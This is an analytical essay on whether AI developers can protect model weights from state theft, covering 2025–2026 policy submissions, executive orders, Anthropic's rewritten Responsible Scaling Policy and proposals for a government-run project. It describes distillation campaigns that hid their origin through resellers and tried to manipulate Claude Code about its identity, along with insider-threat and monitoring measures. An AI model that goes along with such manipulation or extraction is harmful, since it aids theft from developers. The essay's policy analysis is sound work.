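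Asking for a binding rule can cost a company little if the government is likely to ignore the request. If a rule would cost a company $500 million and the request raises the chance of its adoption by four percentage points, the expected cost is $20 million, which a large developer might pay for the goodwill of its staff and customers. A company with better security than its rivals could also profit from a security requirement for federal contracts, because its rivals would lose those contracts until they caught up. But asking this administration for regulation risked annoying it, which makes Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing somewhat better evidence of sincerity.

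Only a few of the requests, therefore, would have bound the companies: Anthropic's purchasing requirement, conditional testing rule and restrictions on exporting weights, and OpenAI's controls for data centres abroad. None would have required a developer to reach a specified level of security in the US.

### A think tank with nothing to sell

The most direct statement that companies are unable to do better came from outside the industry, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a non-profit research group. The institute wrote in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) that state hacking and espionage might be surpassing what "even the most well-resourced companies can effectively counter alone". It added that only governments have the legal authority, the intelligence and the ability to coordinate whole industries that such protection requires.

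Its requests were also more specific. It wanted NIST, the federal standards agency, to write standards equivalent to SL4 and SL5 for protecting model weights, and the government to fund research into the technology those levels need. It asked for similar standards for training data and research methods. It also asked the government to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector, like electricity or banking, with the Department of Homeland Security responsible for helping it. It wanted developers to receive classified briefings, and intelligence agencies to prioritize finding out which states were targeting them.

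Much of this overlaps with Anthropic's list, which suggests that Anthropic asked for things an independent specialist would consider useful. The main difference is that the institute specified which attackers to stop and what level of protection was required. An official could check in 2028 whether an SL5 standard existed, but it would be harder to check whether "collaboration" had improved.

The institute did not ask for compulsory security either. A worried organisation with no commercial interest can evidently prefer standards and assistance to mandates, at least when it is addressing an administration hostile to mandates. The developers' preference for voluntary measures is therefore weaker evidence that they don't believe AI is dangerous. The Institute for Progress, which blamed market failure, had proposed a compromise in which companies would get cheap power in exchange for accepting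 compulsory security. No developer proposed anything similar for its domestic data centres.

A developer could have innocent reasons for not writing, as the institute did, that companies alone can't stop a state. The admission would alarm customers and investors and might encourage thieves. But a developer could have avoided most of that by describing the problem as one the whole industry shares.

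### What the Action Plan promised

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the plan mostly concerns deregulation, federal purchasing, infrastructure, chip manufacturing and research. In it, the White House also answered the developers' security requests by telling the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had replaced the AI Safety Institute, to help leading developers protect their work from hackers, insiders and other threats.

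The offer was broader than most developers had requested, since none had asked for help with their own insiders. Two months earlier, Anthropic had stopped requiring its safeguards to protect against its best-placed insiders. But the White House set no deadline, budget or level of protection, so there was no way to tell whether the agencies had done what it asked.

The plan was more specific about the government's own needs. It called for technical standards for military and intelligence data centres that could resist attacks by the most capable states. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats among critical infrastructure sectors, but AI development was not officially one of those sectors.

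Anthropic welcomed the plan and said many of the recommendations matched its own. Its criticism was about two other subjects. It objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, and it wanted the law to require leading developers to meet "basic and publicly-verifiable standards" for managing catastrophic risks. This request for binding standards was firmer than what it had asked for in March, but it covered disclosure and risk management and did not set a level of protection against theft.

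OpenAI wrote to the White House science office again that October, mainly about building data centres and training workers (OpenAI, 2025). The last of the letter's four aims was for AI to protect American security interests, partly through the federal government's use of it.

### Orders and agreements in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Its instructions cover defending government computers, finding software flaws, prosecuting people who hack with AI, and creating a voluntary scheme for government access to powerful new models. However, none of them covers how developers should protect their weights.

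Under that scheme, a developer can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. While it has access, the government must accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. The scheme sets no matching conditions for the developer, which keeps the original model. The president also ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing requirement.

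According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft in May had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed to cut this to 14. BGR doesn't say which companies they worked for. Longer access can delay a release, so their lobbying fits the incentive explanation, but a company that thought the review pointless would have lobbied the same way.

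A national security memorandum that the president signed later in June came closer to what the developers had requested 15 months earlier, because it offered direct help. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the memorandum offers partnerships to "willing private-sector companies" to secure leading American AI against global threats. The fact sheet does not name any company that had accepted or explain what the partnerships would involve. The memorandum also orders more high-security computing facilities, but they are to run the AI that national security agencies use.

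The same administration also gave companies a reason to be wary of its help. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, as the Center for American Progress recounts. In 2025, Anthropic had itself recommended export restrictions on certain model weights. A company that has just had to withdraw its best products may hesitate to show federal officials how it stores them, even if it sincerely fears theft.

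The voluntary scheme took shape in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed to it at a White House meeting, and that the government did not publish the terms. Those terms may include security conditions.

The White House Accord followed on 29 September, signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

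In December the signatories agreed to deadlines. Each must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the deadline carries no penalty. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

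The Accord could matter a great deal for weight security or not at all, depending on what the January standards cover. An auditor with the inside access that RAND lacked could say whether Anthropic really limits how many people can reach the weights, and whether its layers of defence work independently. If the standards cover only what models do for customers, the auditor will have no reason to examine either question. A company that wanted outsiders to trust its security could still ask its auditor to check how well the weights are protected.

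### Shared intelligence about distillation

The best public example of the intelligence sharing that developers had requested concerns distillation, not stolen weights. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

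They describe how the Chinese companies sent their questions through cloud providers and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another. MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

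The agencies recommend that American developers look for accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscriptions, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. Each company sees only its own traffic, so the government can help by combining evidence from several companies.

The advisory came late. The agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation by early 2025. Much of the evidence about suspicious accounts must also have come from the developers' own records, since the Chinese companies were using those developers' services. Some of the dates look unreliable. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

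None of the three recommendations would stop someone from stealing weights, because a spy who copies the file does not need an account or a subscription. The agencies may well have given companies better information about such spies in secret, as one would expect. Still, the advisory deals with a threat that takes customers directly from developers. Government and industry seem to have found it easier to cooperate on an existing commercial loss than on a possible theft.

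### The developers' proposals in 2026

By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking Congress for rules that would bind them. Fatima Faisal Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, compares the two sets of proposals in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) and goes through OpenAI's plan in detail.

| Subject | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on government testing | Purely voluntary | Mandatory before release, but the tester cannot block it |
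| OpenAI on state laws | Override them | Put similar rules into federal law, then override them |
| OpenAI on liability | Protection for companies that join a partnership | No blanket protection for severe harms |
| Anthropic on government testing | Mandatory if evidence shows critical risks | Mandatory, and the government can block or reverse a release |

OpenAI's position changed more. In 2025 it offered access to its models in return for relief from regulation, and 15 months later it proposed mandatory testing and yearly outside audits. The later proposal is better evidence that its leaders take the danger seriously than anything in its earlier submission.

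Khan gives reasons for caution. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model if the government failed to finish testing by a deadline, so short staffing at the agency would not prevent a release. Methods for measuring some of the worst risks do not exist yet. If Congress cancelled state laws before the federal system was ready, companies would temporarily face fewer rules than they do now. Audits would check whether a company followed its own safety framework, and OpenAI's 2025 framework described its security standard only in general terms.

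Anthropic's proposal would cost it more, because the company could lose months of sales if the government blocked a release. Anthropic published the proposal in the same month that the government forced two of the company's models off the market, so it must have known the government might use such a power.

But both proposals are mainly about release. They would help protect the public from misuse by a company's customers, but would do nothing to prevent theft of a model before launch. A long review might increase the risk of theft, since a finished, valuable model would sit in storage without earning income to pay for its protection. The developers had become willing to accept federal inspection of their products, but had not asked for comparable inspection of how they secure their models.

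In its 2026 plan, OpenAI wrote that the federal government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, cybersecurity expertise and secure computing. This is close to saying that companies are unable to do better on security, but OpenAI used it to argue that the government should evaluate models. Khan adds that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use this expertise do not yet exist in usable form. Developers had asked for both in March 2025.

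### Slow government or quiet companies

The government was slow. It made an explicit offer of security partnerships 15 months after the developers' requests, and NIST was still consulting on draft guidance for AI data centres in September 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks that just developing the option of protecting some weights from states could take years, because it is hard to secure a model that untrusted customers are constantly using. It recommends a joint effort by several agencies to make the highest levels of security achievable for companies. But CSET also says that agencies can pass on what they know about running secure facilities even when their intelligence is too secret to share, so that help could have begun in 2025.

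This supports the inability explanation where companies depend on the state, but it does less to explain why their security was no better than SL3. If the government had immediately granted all eight of Anthropic's requests, the company would have known more about its attackers and had clearer standards to follow. It would still have had to build the barriers around its weights and cut the number of people who could access them.

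Whether companies used the help they received is harder to judge. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Eight AI companies also agreed that month to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. But an unworried company might have agreed to the testing for goodwill and to the Pentagon work for revenue. Better evidence would be whether companies took up the partnerships against global threats and let government specialists attack their defences, though both sides would have reason to keep that secret.

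The public record shows how the companies lobby when an issue matters to them. OpenAI gave copyright a chapter and predicted defeat if it lost. Industry officials argued over how many days the government could spend with a model, and the final order allowed a third as many days as the draft. There was no comparable public campaign for SL5 standards. Opposition explains part of this difference. Authors and film stars were fighting the companies over copyright, while nobody was lobbying against protection from Chinese espionage, and a request without opponents needs less campaigning. Such a request should also be easier to win, but by the end of 2026 the companies had not visibly won it.

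Anthropic asked for faster clearances and shared intelligence, which are part of the help that, according to RAND and Ladish, only a state can give. OpenAI and Google asked for less, and none of the three asked the government to test its defences or help screen the people who handle its weights. If the lack of such help had been the main obstacle to reaching SL5, the companies would probably have put it near the top of their lists. The omission suggests that in March 2025 they were not yet seriously trying to reach that level, either because they thought their models did not need it or because they did not want to bear the cost.

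## Anthropic's 2026 change from a company commitment to an industry recommendation

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company had promised to have protection against state hackers ready by the time its models needed it. It now recommends that protection to the whole industry and no longer promises to provide it on its own. In the rewrite, Anthropic came much closer to saying that it was unable to protect its models alone than it had in March 2025, when it told the White House what help it wanted with security. This is the clearest case of a developer using the inability explanation to change its policy.

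### What Anthropic had promised

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model passed a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or restrict the model and stop training stronger ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, required protection against states at two of these levels.

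The more important one was AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic would then need at least ASL-4 security, one step above the ASL-3 safeguards it switched on that month. It described ASL-4 as protection against theft of model weights by "state-level adversaries" and said it might need something stronger. It also expected to need ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

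Anthropic had not written down what ASL-4 would involve, so nobody outside the company could check its progress. But its official position in May 2025 was that the safeguards in the policy were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

The promise was also conditional, though the condition was in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a research group that studies how to govern AI, traces the condition through the earlier editions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later it broadened the condition so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the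 US government to regulate.

### From promise to recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, gives two lists of safeguards for each dangerous ability. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the second covers what it thinks every leading developer should do. Protection against states appears only in the second list. The thresholds for weapons changed somewhat between the editions, so the first row below is an approximate match.

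| What AI can do | Version 2.2, Anthropic's duty | Version 3.0, Anthropic's plan | Version 3.0, advice to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons | ASL-4 security expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | "Moonshot" research into unusual security methods, and AI that searches records of development work for threats | Roughly SL4 |

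Anthropic also recommends that developers with AI this advanced be able to stop malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Its own ASL-3 standard does not require protection against employees who can reach the systems that process the model weights.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous but could not prove the danger either, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, the federal government had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness and growth. Third, the higher safeguards were "very hard to meet unilaterally" and might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". By contrast, it said it had put ASL-3 in place alone and at reasonable cost.

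Anthropic also said that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance would be easy, and that it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. This counts in its favour, since few outsiders would have noticed the change in definition.

As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. Its old policy set strong future safeguards as the default but let Anthropic go lower if its rivals did. The new policy sets a weaker default, and Anthropic goes higher only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

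### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February and has had particular trouble defining the research threshold. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress.

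Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double the normal rate. Anthropic compares the new rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

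Doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a year at double the rate would require a gain of about 81-fold.

In its amended prospectus of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with its earlier drafts. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In mid-November the newest entry on its policy page was still the August risk report, so version 3.4 appears to apply.

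Outsiders cannot check the forecast because Anthropic redacted its predictions about future models, saying they could help other developers. But METR's findings give some outside support to the idea that the threshold was near. METR calculated from the unredacted August report that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

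Under version 3.4, Anthropic must fund and complete its moonshot projects, keep central records of all critical development work, and use AI to search those records for signs of intruders and disloyal insiders. It does not have to reach SL4, set a date for reaching it, or hold back a model until it does. Anthropic had reported on 2 April that it had already launched the moonshot projects. The November announcement therefore added little to what the company was already doing about theft.

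Version 2.2 would probably have demanded much more. Its threshold concerned what a particular model could do, and it required Anthropic to show that a model was comfortably below that threshold. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, does not meet the new threshold, but calls this judgement "uncertain". Under the old policy, the company would have had difficulty continuing without ASL-4 security unless it used the exception that applied when rivals were careless.

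Some of the new policy's consequences are unclear. Anthropic promised outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and certain delays, once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. In November it said the threshold had been met but didn't name a model. It told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

### Evidence about SL5, a decision about SL4

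RAND's "not possible" refers to SL5, but Anthropic stopped promising something closer to SL4. The difficulty of SL5 does not show that a company cannot reach SL4, and hardly any of RAND's measures for SL4 need a state's powers.

The mismatch comes partly from Anthropic's wording. It recommends that no group, even one backed by "top-tier states", should become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing a model, and then says that this would probably take about SL4. But SL4 is not meant to stop the most capable states' highest-priority operations, and a model that could double the speed of AI research would surely be a top target. Anthropic was right to cite RAND's finding if it means the goal literally, which would require SL5, but it needs other evidence if it means SL4.

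The two may be compatible because, under one sentence in the policy, developers need to defend only against attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. If the strongest states belonged to such a regime, SL4 might be enough against everyone else. No such regime exists, so by that standard SL4 currently looks too low.

The other evidence comes mainly from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in a personal capacity on the day of its release. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the old ASL-4 thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to make the weights safe from state-backed hackers in that time unless Anthropic paused AI development, possibly for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, for instance by offering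 its models only in very limited settings.

Karnofsky has inside knowledge of the company, and his claim is about the relevant attackers. But he does not say how long each SL4 measure would take, and in his longer defense of the claim he also quotes RAND on SL5. He is also an interested party because, as one commenter pointed out, he stood to gain from Anthropic's sale of shares through his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

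Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agrees with him on the technical point. Habryka replied that he had been telling Anthropic's employees for years that they could not secure the company against state hackers and would end up changing the commitment. He is one of the company's sharpest critics and had no wish to excuse it. However, he describes his background in computer security as amateur, so his agreement adds less than a specialist's would.

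Together these views make it likely that Anthropic could not have reached SL4 by the end of 2026 while operating normally. They are weaker evidence of what it could have done with an earlier start. Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic prepared little in advance. Work on ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but ASL-4 seemed "daunting and abstract". Staff felt they could either try "Hail Marys", long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. A firm behaves this way in Gordon and Loeb's second model, where information that is too exposed is not worth defending.

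Anthropic's moonshot projects look like those Hail Marys. Trying a few makes sense if the ordinary route takes years and one success could shorten it. But much of RAND's SL4 list, such as limited-capacity cables and separate rooms without phones, needs no new research. Anthropic could put these measures in place while the research continues, though version 3.4 doesn't commit it to doing so.

### Cannot, or cannot without falling behind

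Karnofsky concedes in his two exceptions that Anthropic could protect its weights much better if it accepted a long delay. So he claims that the company cannot do this without falling behind, which is inability only in the loose sense.

Anthropic's reason for refusing the delay is a collective-action problem, in which each party's sacrifice achieves little unless the others make it too. The risk to the public depends on every developer. If a careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. A pause could then raise the total risk even if it lowered the risk from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic says that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

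Some invented figures show how this applies to theft. Suppose three developers have equally good models, a foreign state tries to steal all three, and each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success. The state then has a 66% chance of getting at least one. If one developer cuts its risk to 5%, the state's chance falls only to 53%. If all three do so, it falls to 14%. The first developer to improve lowers the state's chance by 12 percentage points and the last lowers it by 23, though each may have spent the same amount.

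However, a developer so far ahead that only its model is worth stealing can lower the risk from 30% to 5% by itself. The argument is therefore a much better excuse for a company with close competitors than for one that far ahead.

It also assumes that the rivals would all prefer to be careful together. Karnofsky doubts this. He thinks some companies not far behind Anthropic would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and he does not see the race as a coordination problem. If he is right, the conditions that trigger Anthropic's promises will seldom be met.

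A company that only wanted to win would make the same argument. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is to have its AI improve its AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. So the ability that Anthropic thinks calls for SL4 across the industry is also the one it most needs commercially. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to find the safety argument convincing, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

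### Promises that depend on rivals

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic says what it would do in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay until it has one or loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does |
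| It has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | To make a significant effort to catch up, without necessarily delaying |

The first two are real promises to delay, and the recommended SL4 security would be part of the argument Anthropic has to make. But they depend on evidence that companies rarely have about their competitors' unreleased models and secret defences. If Brundage is right that no developer leads by more than a few months, the first promise may never apply. The second does not apply if even one relevant competitor is careless.

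Karnofsky says the appendix is meant to signal intentions, not to solve a coordination problem, and that its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. He opposes stricter terms because they could force Anthropic into a costly pause that nobody thought useful. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision with the company.

Anthropic's competitors already had similar clauses before its 2026 change. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic took much the same position a year later. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is closer to the exception in Anthropic's earlier policy. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system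 without comparable safeguards, but it says it will first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

All three companies have therefore told the public that their strongest safeguards may depend on what their competitors do, as the incentive explanation predicts. This lets each company use the others as an excuse, which a government could remove by imposing the same security rule on all of them.

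### Did Anthropic believe its promise?

Many people had taken the old policy as a firm commitment. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told a sceptic on LessWrong that the security conditions alone could trigger a pause. Habryka says Anthropic employees assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says that when he doubted the security targets, they told him he did not understand the subject. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the company broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

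Hubinger replied in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been explaining what the text said, not predicting that it would never change. He wrote that the policy was supposed to lead to regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. Habryka answered that a company has not committed itself to a pause if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Habryka's argument is stronger, because a reader in 2023 wanted to know what Anthropic would do, and the wording mattered only as a guide to that.

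Karnofsky helped devise policies of this kind before he joined Anthropic, and says he already thought that companies could not protect against states if powerful AI came very soon. He hoped they would work towards that protection anyway and "figure something out". He began pushing for the new policy in February 2025. Three months later Anthropic published version 2.2, in which it said the safeguards were achievable.

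This suggests the inability argument is sincere, at least in his case, since he held the view before it became convenient. It is less flattering to Anthropic, which for about a year left a public promise in place that a senior adviser on the policy thought it should drop. During that time, the company wrote to the White House about security without mentioning that it might be unable to keep the promise.

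Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to think it better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and lost ground, or it could have kept the promise and used the exit when it needed to. They argue that the second option would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its models added. They had never expected it to pause. Karnofsky says he felt a similar temptation under the old rules, when declaring a model over the threshold could have done the company great damage. He says there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell below it.

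Anthropic's November announcement supports him on this point. Anthropic said it had crossed the research threshold less than nine months after removing the penalty for doing so. A company that thought the danger was imaginary could have kept the old promise and continued to find that its models fell just below the threshold. But the announcement also showed prospective investors that Anthropic's research was speeding up, so the company had little to lose by making it.

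This change weakens the timing explanation most, because Anthropic had named the level of danger at which it would need heavy protection, expected to reach that level soon, and withdrew the promise before reaching it.

Anthropic could have replaced the promise with one it was able to keep. Williams and Freund suggest a commitment to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, which include the security research. This would have cost far less than a pause and required nothing from rivals or the government. Neither inability nor the collective-action argument explains why Anthropic made no such commitment.

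## Whether a government-run project would be more secure

Anthropic stopped promising protection against state hackers partly because it thought no company could provide that protection alone. Some people who share that view go further and conclude that the state should run the most advanced AI work itself and guard it like a weapons programme.

### The argument for a takeover

The best-known version is Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series. His argument about security has six steps:

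1. AI much smarter than people will decide wars, and a lead of a few months could settle the outcome.
2. When China's leaders understand this, they will make stealing it their spies' first priority.
3. A private company probably cannot withstand an attack of that kind.
4. Stopping it would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside rooms built for handling secrets, limits on staff leaving, and physical protection for data centres. Companies would need the intelligence agencies for this.
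5. Regulation is too slow for a period in which AI improves itself and the situation changes every week.
6. The government must therefore lead the work, and should start before the crisis.

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to justify a government-run project. He also predicted that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone wanted it. He imagines a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with the companies as contractors like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than the army employing the researchers. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would pay for much of the computing, and the Senate might confirm the people in charge.

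Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where it moves from needing the intelligence agencies to needing a government project. He writes that good enough security will require "extensive cooperation" from those agencies, but they could cooperate with a private company. His point that regulation is slow is meant to show why a government project is still needed, but it applies better to decisions in a crisis, such as whether to delay a training run, than to guards and isolated networks, which a government could require years ahead.

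In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It spelled out two measures: long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for their supplies under defence-production rules. These would speed up the work but would not make it harder to steal.

Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, make the security case in much more detail. They spent a year interviewing over 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and AI researchers. In their account, the state can do several things that a company cannot:

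- It knows what the best attackers can do, and the NSA could use that knowledge to test companies' defences.
- It has classified standards for shielding computers, which can otherwise leak information through the signals they give off.
- It can threaten to retaliate. No building is impenetrable, so Harris and Harris want defences good enough to show who attacked.
- It can disrupt a foreign agency's operations before they reach the target. A company that tried this would probably be breaking the law.

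The last two are the best arguments for heavy state involvement, because a company can't buy them. But a government can also retaliate for an attack on a private company.

Their interviews also give some evidence of what companies believe. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone access and copy the company's most valuable weights. He said managers knew and did nothing for months. Yet Harris and Harris came away convinced that people at the leading companies sincerely expect very powerful AI soon. To explain this, another former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders know about Chinese spying and "don't care", because nobody will dismiss them for bad security, while slowing down could make them lose the race. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge. His guess is a harsh version of the incentive explanation, and it assumes that the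 leaders take AI seriously. The sources are anonymous and were describing OpenAI before most of the changes it made in 2025.

### The government's own losses

American agencies have lost many of the secrets they were best equipped to protect. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of classified files. From 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. North Korea used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Russia used the same tool in another attack that cost companies billions of dollars. In 2017 WikiLeaks published the CIA's hacking tools, and a jury later convicted one of the agency's former programmers of leaking them.

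The stolen hacking tools are the closest parallel to model weights, because anyone who copied the files could use them. The CIA's own inquiry found that the unit responsible had put building new tools ahead of protecting those it had. It also concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks hadn't published the material. The CIA plainly thought its cyberweapons were dangerous, so an organisation can believe in a danger, have the powers of a state available, and still neglect security because its staff are busy building things.

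Even the Manhattan Project leaked. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which closely copied it for its first nuclear test in 1949. Stalin knew about the project, though Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not.

An advocate of a government project can fairly reply that this record offers no comparison with AI companies. Intelligence agencies hold more secrets than an AI company does, and skilled opponents have been attacking them for much longer. Their secrets are also harder to protect. Thousands of analysts need to read intelligence reports, and hacking tools have to be used outside the agency, whereas the weights of a research model can stay on one isolated network. A government project might therefore protect weights better than the NSA protected its tools.

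But the record does weaken the claim that official vetting is indispensable, since Snowden, the CIA programmer and Fuchs had all passed it. It also raises a doubt about Aschenbrenner's defence-contractor model, because China stole designs for the F-35 from companies in the supply chain of its main contractor, Lockheed Martin. A government project that relied on AI companies and their suppliers would still have to protect many of the same offices and computers.

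### Clearances, recruitment and delay

Harris and Harris criticize the government's security clearances. Specialists told them that the process for Top Secret clearance is too slow and ignores useful information, including some that the government already holds. They think a well-chosen private firm could check people better and much faster. The main thing they want from the government is an executive order that would let AI companies hire and dismiss people based on such checks without fear of being sued. A president could sign that order without taking over a company.

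Strict vetting would exclude many of the people who do the work. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at the leading companies were born abroad, and that many are Chinese nationals. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objects to an "AI Manhattan Project" partly because he expects that many researchers would fail to get clearance and that keeping secrets from a superpower would badly hurt American competitiveness.

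Harris and Harris reply that the government could expand an existing scheme for employing foreign experts at its national laboratories. They also think that many of the best researchers see their work as a calling and would put up with a remote site and close surveillance to stay involved. That may be true, but accepting those conditions is harder than talking about them in an interview, especially for someone with a family in San Francisco.

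The project would also take a long time to set up. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, an official committee took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000 for his research. His colleague Leo Szilard thought official slowness delayed the project by at least a year. The full effort began only in December 1941. A similar delay today would span several generations of models.

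A secure government-run project would probably need new data centres. Harris and Harris report that several teams were studying whether engineers could bring an existing data centre up to the necessary standard, and that their preliminary answer was no. A government that took over the companies tomorrow would still have to keep the weights in the data centres they use now until new ones were built.

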